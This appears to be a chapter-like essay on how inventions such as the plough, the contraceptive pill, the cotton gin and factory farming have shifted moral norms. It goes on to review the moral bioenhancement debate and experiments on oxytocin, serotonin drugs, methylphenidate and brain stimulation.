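Historians and economists can study moral change from long before the first opinion poll through laws, prices, census returns and folk tales. In recent decades they have used such records to trace the moral effects of tools whose inventors had no moral aim. For example, farmers adopted the plough to get bigger harvests and probably didn't think about how it would affect their descendants' beliefs about women.

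### How an invention can change morals

In 2023, John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra sorted the ways technology changes moral beliefs and practices into six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Invention | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New options | Mechanical ventilator | Doctors could keep a body working after the brain had stopped, and had to decide whether they might take its organs |
| Changed costs | Anonymous online comments | People could insult a stranger at little risk to themselves |
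| New relationships | Cheap long-distance travel | A gay teenager in a hostile village could move to a city and find friends |
| Changed expectations | Email on phones | Colleagues began to expect answers in the evening |
| Changed balance of power | Phone cameras | Citizens could film a violent policeman |
| Changed perception | Ultrasound | Parents could see a foetus as a separate individual, or as a patient |

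*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to their taxonomy, adds that new technology often affects morality through new concepts, and uses brain death as an example. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had died, and such a patient was neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors treat the permanent loss of brain function as death. Where the law accepted this, removing the patient's heart for transplant no longer counted as killing. Japan had the same ventilators but did not accept brain death for transplants until 1997, so the technology alone did not settle whether these patients were dead.

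These mechanisms can work in either direction. The police can use cameras too, to identify protesters. Several may also operate at once. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Steinert and colleagues (2022) found a variety of them in four historical episodes of radical moral change.

### Does security make people more tolerant?

Technology might still generally improve morals if it makes people safer and richer, and if safety and wealth improve their values. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued this from the 1970s onwards. He assumed that people most value what is scarce, and that their priorities largely settle by early adulthood. People who grow up without fear of hunger or violence should therefore care more about freedom and self-expression for the rest of their lives, and a society's values should change some decades after its prosperity does.

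Inglehart tested this by asking people to choose the two most important of four goals for their country: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. In six Western European countries around 1970, those who chose order and prices outnumbered those who chose free speech and more say by about four to one. By the early 2000s the two groups were roughly equal. He and Christian Welzel extended the work to 81 societies in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). People in richer societies were generally more tolerant of homosexuality, more willing to sign a petition and more inclined to trust others.

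Researchers mostly accept the correlation but often disagree about its cause. In the 1990s Harold Clarke and colleagues showed that the four-goal question is sensitive to inflation. When prices stop rising, people stop choosing the goal of fighting inflation, so they look less materialistic even if they fear losing their jobs. Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson (2018) used the answers of successive generations to estimate how values had changed over the twentieth century, and found that secular and tolerant values tended to rise before incomes did.

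Some Gulf states are also a problem for the argument, because oil made them very rich without making them very liberal. Inglehart and Welzel replied that oil revenue doesn't bring the education and varied work that growth usually brings. This is plausible, but it implies that material security is not enough by itself.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell proposed how security might make morality more inclusive. They were answering the view that evolution gave humans a tribal morality that cannot extend far beyond the group. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they sense predators while they are developing, and Buchanan and Powell think human hostility to outsiders is similarly conditional. For our ancestors, strangers could bring disease, violence or competition for food. In their view, people develop an exclusive morality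 where they detect such threats, but can develop an inclusive one where disease is under control, food is plentiful and institutions let strangers cooperate safely.

On this account, an inclusive morality can collapse within a few years because people keep the capacity for an exclusive one. Even a false threat can cause the collapse. Nazi propagandists described Jews as parasites and carriers of disease, which are the signals the theory says people respond to. Buchanan and Powell therefore put more hope in changing people's surroundings than in changing their biology.

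Including imagined threats makes the theory harder to test. If a prosperous society turns on a minority, the theory's defenders can always say that people felt threatened. But the theory also makes a testable prediction, that favouritism towards one's own group goes with disease and weak institutions. Daniel Hruschka and Joseph Henrich compared countries in 2013 and found that effective government predicted weaker favouritism, while disease added little once they took government into account. This supports the institutional part of the theory more than the biological part.

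Hanno Sauer, a German philosopher, gave more weight to accidents. In his 2023 history of morality, translated as *The Invention of Good and Evil*, he described how material changes repeatedly created new problems of cooperation, which people solved with new social rules. Some of these solutions were terrible. Farming produced a surplus, small elites seized it, and most people lived under steep inequality for thousands of years. Other changes had better results that nobody had planned. The medieval Church's ban on marriage between cousins weakened the clans and, on Sauer's account, helped to produce Europeans who thought of themselves as individuals.

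In *Moral Teleology*, also from 2023, Sauer argued that societies tend to improve morally when they have the right institutions. But this tendency is consistent with slavery and serfdom lasting several thousand years, so it is little comfort to people who have to live through them.

### The plough and women's work

The Danish economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that the plough lowered women's standing. A hoe is light, and a woman can put it down when a child cries. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it. Men therefore did most of the field work in plough societies while women worked at home, and people came to believe that women belonged there.

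Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this idea. They used a catalogue of 1,265 ethnic groups that records whether each traditionally used the plough. They matched these groups to a map of 7,612 languages and to population estimates for every square kilometre to calculate what share of each country's people descend from plough users. They compared that share with women's employment in 2000, controlling for income, climate, land quality and several features of the historical societies.

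The share of women in the labour force was 12.4 percentage points lower in a country where everyone descends from plough users than in a similar country where nobody does. This is a large difference, since the average share across the 165 countries was 51 per cent. Women in countries with more descendants of plough users also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament.

Perhaps societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. To address this possibility, Alesina and colleagues used differences in which crops the land suited. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than millet and sorghum do, and ancient farmers' views on women did not determine which crops their soil suited. Using only the differences in plough use that crop suitability explains, they estimated a larger effect of 21.6 points. However, many more women work today in places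 where the land suits millet and sorghum, even though such land hardly predicted whether people had used the plough. The crops seem to affect women's work in some other way as well, which makes the 21.6-point estimate difficult to trust.

Comparisons within countries found smaller differences. Among 4.5 million women in eight countries, those from plough-using ethnic groups were about 4 percentage points less likely to work than other women in the same district. There was no clear effect in Mongolia, where people lived mainly by herding, or in the Philippines. Alesina and colleagues also found that children of immigrants in Europe and the United States held less equal views about gender if their ancestors had used the plough. These children had grown up with the same laws and job markets as their neighbours, so part of the effect seems to pass down through families.

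Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, repeated the comparison between countries and found that it held up. Plough ancestry predicted folk tales in which men are dominant and women stay at home, but not men's employment, which it should also have predicted if the plough had merely changed labour markets in general. The evidence on immigrants' children was less robust, because the estimates became much less precise when Vu allowed some cultures to hold on to their traditions more firmly than others.

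A more general problem is that neighbouring countries resemble each other in hundreds of ways, so unrelated things can easily seem connected. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) examined 30 studies that trace modern differences to the distant past. They replaced each historical variable with random noise that clustered geographically in the same way, and counted how often the noise appeared to matter. This should happen about 5 per cent of the time in a sound analysis, but it happened 30 per cent of the time in the main plough comparison.

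After Conley and Kelly added simple controls for world region and latitude, the plough result was only just significant (p = 0.045), and it was not significant when they compared it with noise (p = 0.085). The result of a kinship study by Schulz, from the same field as the cousin-marriage research Sauer drew on, weakened similarly, to p = 0.062. When they applied their strictest method to all 30 studies, only two remained significant at the 5 per cent level. They stress that this doesn't disprove any of the findings, because the data may be too coarse to reveal a real effect.

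This problem has less effect on the comparison of women within the same district, so an effect of around 4 points is easier to defend than one of 12 or 21. Even 4 points would be remarkable for a tool that most of these women have never used. The effect also shows that a moral norm can outlast the conditions that made it convenient by centuries, whereas Ogburn's accident law outlasted its own by decades.

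Such norms can still change. Alesina and colleagues note that the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970.

### Contraception

The American government approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. A sexually active woman who uses no contraception has roughly an 85 per cent chance of becoming pregnant within a year, and modern methods cut this to a few per cent. With the pill, a young woman could plan on years of training without giving up sex or marriage. Women's share of first-year law students in the United States rose from about 10 per cent in 1970 to 36 per cent in 1980.

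Many other things changed for women in those years, so Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2002) used differences in when states let unmarried women under 21 get the pill. They found that women with earlier access married later and more often entered the professions. Martha Bailey, Brad Hershbein and Amalia Miller (2012) used similar differences to estimate that the pill accounted for about 10 per cent of the narrowing of the gender pay gap in the 1980s and about 30 per cent in the 1990s. But Caitlin Myers (2017) re-examined the state laws and found that legal abortion had large effects on when young women married and had children, while access to the pill had little effect. The size of the pill's contribution is therefore uncertain, but women's control over childbearing clearly mattered.

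People's moral views changed too. In the early 1970s, 29 per cent of Americans told the General Social Survey that sex before marriage was not wrong at all; by about 2012, 58 per cent did. Religious conservatives would call this moral decline. Women's access to the professions counts as progress by a wider range of standards, including Singer's, because it gives more weight to the interests of half the population.

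Governments decided who could benefit from birth control. Connecticut banned even married couples from using contraceptives until the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1965, and Japan did not approve the pill until 1999. In 1976 and 1977, during India's state of emergency, officials with quotas to meet had about eight million people sterilised, many under pressure or by force.

### The cotton gin and the end of slavery

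Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794. A worker could remove the seeds from about a pound of short-fibred cotton a day by hand, or from about fifty pounds with a small gin. The gin saved labour, but it increased the demand for slaves because removing the seeds had been the bottleneck. With the gin, planters could sell almost as much cotton as they could grow, and all of it still had to be picked by hand.

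| United States | 1790 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton crop | about 3,000 bales | about 4 million bales |
| Enslaved people | about 0.7 million | about 3.95 million |
| Enslaved share of the population | 18% | 13% |

The whole American population grew eightfold over these years (last row), so the number of enslaved people (second row) would probably have risen a good deal even without the gin. The gin's influence is easier to see in where enslaved people lived and what buyers paid for them. Owners and traders moved about a million people from the older slave states to the new cotton lands, and the price of a young field hand in New Orleans roughly tripled, to about $1,800 in 1860.

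Moral concern about slavery weakened as prices rose. In 1782 Virginia made it easier for owners to free their slaves, but in 1806 it made it harder again. Many slaveholders of Thomas Jefferson's generation had called slavery an evil that they did not know how to end, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good". The northern states, where cotton doesn't grow, had all passed laws to end slavery by 1804.

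The gin was only one cause. Rice and tobacco planters were already making money from slavery, older kinds of gin existed, and the demand for cotton came from the new spinning mills in Britain. If Whitney had never lived, someone else would probably have built a similar machine within a few years.

Aristotle remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and some people have credited later machines, such as the steam engine, with ending slavery. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery once its sugar colonies were in decline and industrial capitalism no longer needed them.

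The economic evidence mostly contradicts this. Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave colonies were still growing in value when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that American slave owners earned about 10 per cent a year on the people they bought, as good a return as they could get elsewhere. Historians have attacked much else in that book, but few now doubt that slavery was profitable. Just before the Civil War, steam-powered British mills got about three-quarters of their cotton from the American South. Mechanical cotton pickers did not go on general sale until the 1940s, some eighty years after emancipation.

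Abolition was also expensive. Parliament paid slave owners 20 million pounds in compensation, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

Some 1.3 million British people signed petitions for abolition in 1833, when living conditions were poor and life expectancy was around forty, so a society can evidently widen its moral concern without much security. Enslaved people also pushed for change by revolting, in Saint-Domingue in 1791 and Jamaica in 1831, which made slavery more dangerous and expensive to maintain.

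Machines may still have helped to end slavery. Cheap printing helped abolitionists spread their pamphlets, and factories and railways helped the North win the Civil War. But slavery stayed profitable despite these machines, so people had to decide to end it.

### Chickens

According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered about 8 billion land animals for meat in 1961. In recent years they have slaughtered more than 80 billion a year, over 75 billion of them chickens. The annual number per person rose from fewer than three to about ten. Researchers estimate that people also kill around 100 billion farmed fish each year, give or take several tens of billions.

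Several inventions made this possible. Vitamin D supplements let farmers raise chickens indoors without sunlight, antibiotics let them crowd the birds together, and selective breeding made the birds grow faster. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 breed weighed 4.2 kilograms, which is often more than a modern chicken's legs and heart can easily support.

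Many people who eat these animals say they disapprove of factory farming. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, 49 per cent of US adults supported banning it, though nearly all of the country's meat comes from factory farms. Eating meat may also reduce concern for animals. In a small experiment by Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2010), participants who had just eaten dried beef thought fewer kinds of animal deserved moral concern than those who had eaten nuts.

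This is a problem for the security argument, because the people who grew up richest and safest pay for most of this farming. They express more concern for animals than their grandparents did, but eat far more chicken. Laws can improve the animals' conditions a little even where farmers have the same technology. The European Union banned the barest type of cage for laying hens from 2012, while many American states still allow it.

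### The price of acting well

Technology mainly changes how much people must give up to act well. Suppose a hundred shoppers would each pay extra for meat produced without cruelty, one up to a pound, another up to two pounds, and so on up to a hundred. If the meat costs 81 pounds extra, twenty of them will buy it. If a new process cuts this to 31 pounds, seventy will. The animals are much better off, but none of the shoppers has matured morally, and if the price goes back up, fifty of the seventy will stop buying.

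It is still good when acting well becomes easier. This can even lead to moral maturation, if people who have got used to acting well come to care about it. But people may mistake easier circumstances for a change in values, and the difference only becomes clear when acting well becomes hard again. British abolition reflected a change in values by this test, since people supported it at considerable cost. The tolerance of rich and peaceful countries has mostly not been tested this way, and Buchanan and Powell give reasons to fear that some of it would not last.

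Who controls an invention largely determines who benefits from it. Planters owned the cotton gins, and the people who picked the cotton had no say in their use. Women gained from the pill where the law let them decide whether to take it, while Indian villagers lost control of their fertility to officials. Institutions can correct such imbalances when the losers have votes, allies or the power to revolt. Chickens cannot vote or revolt, so their welfare depends entirely on how much people will pay to improve it.

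## From 2008: drugs and brain stimulation as moral enhancement

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that scientists urgently need to develop treatments that improve people's morals. Such treatments would differ from the plough, the pill and the cotton gin, which nobody designed for that purpose. Researchers have tested whether hormones, antidepressants, stimulants, electric currents and psychedelics affect traits such as trust, honesty and reluctance to hurt people. Some of these seem to change how people behave, usually for an hour or two.

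### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Their argument starts with the claim that doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defended it with the example of a car. On any ordinary day a driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but most drivers never get a chance to save that many, because a rescuer has to come across people in danger and be able to remove the danger.

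The British bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, found this "totally implausible". Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school can save hundreds of people in minutes, and in December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa stopped a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board. Harris also pointed to vaccines, which keep saving lives indefinitely. Persson and Savulescu replied that chances like Schuringa's are rare and nobody can arrange to have one. As for vaccines, eradicating smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people that century, took a worldwide campaign from 1967 to 1977. Anyone who released a modified strain in every major airport could kill as many people much faster.

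The argument requires only a weaker claim than this general one, that some harms cannot be undone. Persson and Savulescu call the worst of these Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. No single act could do as much good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

Persson and Savulescu's next premise is that human moral psychology still suits the conditions of most of history, when people lived in small groups and could affect only their immediate surroundings. People care about their relatives and their own group far more than about distant strangers or later generations. Persson and Savulescu think that altruism and a sense of justice are the two dispositions that matter most, and that both have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in them and partly because women seem to be more altruistic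 than men on average. They suggested using biomedical methods to make men in general more like the men who already resemble women in empathy and aggression.

Meanwhile, science increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. In the mid-twentieth century, only a few governments could. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism, and among so many people, some are bound to want to.

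Their last premise is that education works too slowly. They think people have improved little morally compared with technology since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, because teaching shows people what is right without making them want it strongly enough. The evidence on moral education partly supports this, since even a good course probably improves conduct only slightly.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that scientists should look for biomedical treatments as well as improving education, and in 2008 they added that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory. They admitted that none was imminent and that finding one might take too long.

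### Why almost everyone would need the treatment

The case for compulsory moral enhancement depends mainly on arithmetic. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of *n* such people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula used in the discussion of Ogburn and Anders.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Treatment | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
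|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0.1% |
| 1 million | None | 63% |
| 1 million | Makes everyone half as dangerous | 39% |
| 1 million | Works perfectly on 90% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | Works perfectly on 99% | 1% |

Even a perfect treatment that reaches 99 per cent of these people leaves 10,000 untreated. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. To get back to the 0.1 per cent in the first row, the treatment would have to reach 99.9 per cent of them.

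The table also overstates the benefit of a voluntary programme, because it assumes that people who refuse are no more dangerous than anyone else. If nearly all the danger instead came from a hundred people, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of acting in a given year, the total risk would still be about 63 per cent. If those hundred refused the treatment, the risk would hardly fall even if 99 per cent of the million accepted it.

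*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* offers a solution by comparing bad conduct to an infection. If enough people took the treatment, immoral behaviour would spread less easily, and even untreated people would behave better, just as unvaccinated people are safer from measles when their neighbours are vaccinated. This might work for bribery or littering, which people pick up from each other, but it would do less to stop a lone attacker with a private grievance.

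By the same arithmetic, some remedies could lower the risk without changing anyone's character. Cutting the number of capable people from a million to 10,000 lowers the risk to 1 per cent, just as treating 99 per cent of them would. For example, only two laboratories in the world, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold smallpox virus. But scientific progress can weaken this kind of protection. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post.

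### Science, delay and who would run the programme

Persson and Savulescu wanted moral enhancement quickly, but they warned against cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, implants or genetic changes that improve memory, attention or reasoning. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton (2010) pointed out that this left them with a dilemma. Any treatment that changes people's moral motives will take a lot of new science, and cleverer researchers might be needed to produce it. Stopping scientific progress would prevent the treatment from being developed, but continuing it would give the malicious few better weapons.

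Fenton also thought they undervalued science. They had compared its progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. But the gain isn't small for someone with an incurable disease or failing crops, and humanity may need better science to survive problems such as climate change.

Persson and Savulescu answered that they had called scientific progress worse in one respect, not overall, and that they had never asked researchers to stop. They thought moral enhancement was urgent, so blocking the science that might produce it would have been incoherent. They wanted to direct some of that science towards it. But in their reply to Fenton, *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), they did claim that technical progress had become bad overall about half a century earlier and would remain so until people could handle its products responsibly.

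This removes the contradiction but not the practical problem. If the same research leads to both a weapon and a treatment, the weapon will probably be ready first, because it has to work only once, while a treatment has to pass trials, win approval and reach nearly everyone.

Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, proposed dealing with this in stages. Researchers who work on moral enhancement would get cognitive enhancers first, under regulation. Once they had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, the public could have cognitive enhancers too, if they accepted moral enhancement first. This is more practical than waiting, but the condition would only affect people who want cognitive enhancers through legal channels, so someone already clever enough to build a weapon could avoid moral enhancement by declining the offer.

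Someone also has to run the programme. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014), a post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which Savulescu directed, argued that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, they will design a deficient programme, but if they wait until they have been improved, nobody can start it. Russell had made much the same objection in 1924.

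The circularity isn't complete, since imperfect parents often bring up children who are better than they are. But parents have limited power, and they compete with teachers, friends and books. An authority that could alter the motives of nearly everyone on Earth would have no such competition, and it might well value obedience in its citizens more than justice.

### Freedom to fall

Harris objected most strongly to the loss of freedom. He borrowed a line from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says he made man able to stand "though free to fall". For Harris, freedom lies in the space between knowing what is good and doing it. If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, people would no longer choose to do good, and he saw no virtue in good acts that people have no choice but to do.

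Persson and Savulescu replied with a dilemma about free will. If people can be free even though prior causes determine their choices, then a treatment that makes them choose well more often leaves them as free as before. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment could fully determine them. They added that we do not usually call thoroughly decent people unfree, even though they find some acts unthinkable.

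They tested the idea further with an imaginary computer, the God Machine, which reads people's intentions and intervenes only to prevent atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argued that people would keep extensive freedom under such a machine and that protecting victims justifies the loss of the rest. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questioned whether anything that removes the possibility of choosing to try to be good can count as moral enhancement.

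Persson and Savulescu seem to have the stronger argument about atrocities. Few people would let a massacre happen to preserve the murderer's freedom to choose it, and police already try to make such choices impossible. But their dilemma only concerns how free people are after the treatment. A compulsory drug would also bypass people's judgement about whether to take it, which is an imposition even if the drug leaves them with excellent motives. Hundreds of thousands of harmless people would have to take it for every would-be murderer it stopped.

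### Better motives without better judgement

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that nobody can pursue moral enhancement and cognitive enhancement separately. Cognitive enhancement, they say, aims at cognitive flourishing, which takes more than knowledge. They imagine Derek, who has memorised a vast number of sports statistics but lacks wisdom. His friendships are collapsing and he cannot make sensible everyday decisions. On their view, wisdom is also a moral good, so real cognitive enhancement would make people morally better too, and would be less dangerous than Persson and Savulescu feared.

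This depends heavily on how one defines enhancement. A concentration pill can improve a terrorist's concentration whether or not philosophers think it promotes his flourishing. Persson and Savulescu can also accept that moral improvement sometimes requires clearer thinking, because they deny only that clear thinking is enough.

The other half of Carter and Gordon's argument is harder to answer. They point out that moral improvement has a cognitive side, so better motives alone won't suffice. The first of the four guests leaving the party already means well, but he wrongly believes that coffee has made him fit to drive. A drug that made him kinder might only lead him to offer the others a lift, which would put them in danger too.

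Whether it is good to strengthen or weaken an emotion also depends on the emotion's object. The philosopher Tom Douglas had suggested that reducing a strong aversion to certain racial groups, or an impulse to violence, could improve someone morally. Harris doubted that a drug could ever weaken only the wrong aversions and leave the right ones, such as a strong aversion to someone who tortures your friends. Harris also thought that racism rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. In his view, education, law and public disapproval had already reduced racism dramatically within a century.

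Buchanan and Powell similarly credit past moral progress to changes in people's surroundings and institutions, without biomedical help. Persson and Savulescu accept that education works against racism but suspect that much anti-racism is a façade. They point to Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, where hatred of outsiders flared up again within a few years. Both sides could be right. Institutions have achieved a great deal, but a single collapse could be catastrophic given the weapons Persson and Savulescu have in mind.

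### Oxytocin and trust

For many years the most promising candidate was oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and social attachment. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it makes people more trusting. They used a game in which an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back.

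Of 29 male investors who inhaled oxytocin, 13 sent their partner everything they could, compared with 6 of 29 who inhaled a placebo. The oxytocin group sent 17 per cent more on average. Oxytocin did not make men take more risks in a similar game without a human partner, so it seemed to affect trust in particular.

According to a 2015 review quoted in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six later studies failed to replicate this. Most experiments in the field had been too small. In 2016 Hasse Walum and colleagues estimated that a typical study of oxytocin in healthy people had about a 16 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the usual size. Such studies miss most real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

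Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr from the original team, then ran a much larger test. They recruited 677 men in Germany and Belgium and gave half of them the dose Kosfeld had used, as they explain in *Oxytocin and Trust*. In 2020 they reported that oxytocin did not increase trust in general. Charlotte Kroll and colleagues later tested another 211 people. The reviewing platform Peer Community In Registered Reports had accepted their plan before they looked at the data. They pooled their results with data from 321 of Declerck's participants and again found no meaningful effect.

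Declerck's data did hint that oxytocin might increase trust among men who had little to begin with. Researchers often find such patterns by chance when they search through subgroups, so Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, registered the prediction in advance and recruited 359 such men. AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports that the men entrusted about 15 per cent more to strangers when they were given oxytocin. Pooling them with 219 similar men from the earlier sample raised the estimate to 16.9 per cent. *PNAS* published the study in August 2026. This is much better evidence than the original experiment, although the University of Zurich notes that the team didn't study the biological mechanism and that nobody yet knows whether the result applies to women.

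It is less clear that the effect is moral. In Kosfeld's experiment, oxytocin did not make the strangers send more money back. It may have made investors easier to exploit without making anyone more trustworthy. A very suspicious person might live better with more trust, but Persson and Savulescu worry about people whom others would be wrong to trust.

Oxytocin may also strengthen loyalty to one's own group. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues divided 49 men into groups of three. Each man could keep his money, pay it into a pool that helped his group, or pay it into one that also hurt another group. Men on oxytocin gave more to help their own group but no more to hurt the other. In another experiment with 75 men, those on oxytocin were more likely to refuse to cooperate with a rival group that could hurt their own. Researchers drew wrong conclusions about trust from samples this small,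 so the finding is uncertain. If it is right, oxytocin supports what Bergson called closed morality, which could worsen conflict between groups.

More recent experiments suggest that oxytocin's effect also depends on the kind of choice and the person making it. Most people will give up more money to spare a stranger an electric shock than to spare themselves one. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, a preregistered study of 46 people, this concern for strangers disappeared when participants were trying to avoid losing money, and oxytocin restored it. Yet people on oxytocin chose the more painful option more often overall. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes another study in which the hormone increased donations from men who had suffered more adversity as children and reduced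 donations from other men.

### Drugs for harm and honesty

In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave about thirty volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. On other days the same volunteers took a different drug or a placebo. They judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway train to save five others. On citalopram they were more likely to call such acts wrong. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game, where rejecting an offer punished the person who made it.

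Whether this is moral improvement depends on one's moral theory. Someone who thinks it right to sacrifice one person for five would say that the drug made the volunteers' judgement worse. Harris and a colleague, Sarah Chan, worried that people with a stronger aversion to harm would not have tackled the bomber as Schuringa did. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the dilemmas involved harming an innocent person, and that the other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought it wrong to stop the bomber.

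Judging imaginary dilemmas has no consequences for the participant, so the next experiment used real shocks and real money. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) tested 175 healthy adults. Participants on a placebo gave up about 35 pence on average to spare themselves a shock and 44 pence to spare a stranger one. Those on citalopram gave up about 60 and 73 pence. Those on levodopa, which increases dopamine, gave up about 35 pence in either case, so they did not put the stranger first.

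Citalopram reduced the harm that people were willing to inflict, but they valued the stranger's comfort about a quarter more than their own whether or not they had taken the drug. They seem to have become more averse to shocks in general rather than more concerned about other people. This fits a hypothesis in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that serotonin helps people hold back from actions they expect to have unpleasant results. Of the four parts of moral maturation, the drug may improve restraint a little without widening anyone's concern.

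The most interesting recent result involves methylphenidate (Ritalin), which many healthy people take to help them concentrate. In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026), including Savulescu, gave 151 adults methylphenidate, a placebo, or atomoxetine, a non-stimulant that some people take for the same purpose. About ninety minutes later, each participant rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results. Each roll had an even chance of winning a pound, so if a group reported winning much more than half the time, some of its members were lying.

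People on methylphenidate, a popular cognitive enhancer, lied less than people on the placebo, and Kappes and colleagues could not explain this by better mood or attention. The result is the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu's worry about cognitive enhancement might lead one to expect. This is only one trial, though, and an earlier study of 22 boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) found that methylphenidate made some of them cheat more.

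Other drugs have had weaker or cruder effects. In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues found that one dose of propranolol, a heart drug, reduced automatic racial bias in a test of 36 white volunteers but did not change the attitudes they expressed. A 2025 paper on the sedative lorazepam, *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*, reported no significant effect.

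### Brain stimulation

Researchers can also influence the brain from outside the skull, using magnetic pulses or a weak electric current. They often target the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps people control impulses. In a 2006 study of 52 men, Daria Knoch and colleagues disrupted this region on the right side of the brain in some participants, who then accepted unfair offers more often while still calling them unfair. In a 2017 study of 145 people, Michel Maréchal and colleagues found that applying a current to the same area made participants more honest about die rolls when lying would have benefited themselves, but not when it would have benefited someone else.

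Changes in what people say do not always carry over into what they do. In a 2018 trial of 81 adults, Olivia Choy and colleagues stimulated the prefrontal cortex of some participants. The next day, those participants said they would be less likely to commit the assaults described in two stories, but they did not behave less aggressively in a test where they could stick pins into a virtual doll. In 2022, Bo Yuan and colleagues pooled experiments on electrical brain stimulation and found only a small average effect on helping, sharing and similar behavior.

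Reviewers disagree about what this research shows. *Neuroanatomy and Neurophysiology of the Corrupt-Prone Brain* (2026) treats experiments on bribery as proof that researchers can modify moral behaviour. An earlier review by Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine was much more sceptical. According to Lab Manager's *Study: 'Moral Enhancement' Technologies Are Neither Feasible Nor Wise*, they found that magnetic and electrical stimulation gave inconsistent results and that deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, had no demonstrated effect on moral behaviour. They also warned that antidepressants that reduce aggression can have serious side effects, and that beta blockers such as propranolol dull emotions in general.

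The reviewers agree on more than it seems. Stimulation can alter moral choices in a laboratory, but so can poor sleep. To count as moral enhancement, stimulation would also have to improve those choices, work outside the laboratory and have lasting effects.

### Does any of it last?

No drug, hormone or form of stimulation has yet produced lasting moral maturation in a convincing trial. Most experiments could not have shown it, because they measured one trait once, within a couple of hours of a single dose.

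Psychedelics come closest to moral enhancement. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) notes that some societies have used psychedelic plants for thousands of years, usually as part of a spiritual discipline, to encourage qualities that most people would call moral improvements. The drug by itself may not do much. In a 2017 study, Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave 32 volunteers psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. The volunteers felt more empathy with people in photographs but judged moral dilemmas as before.

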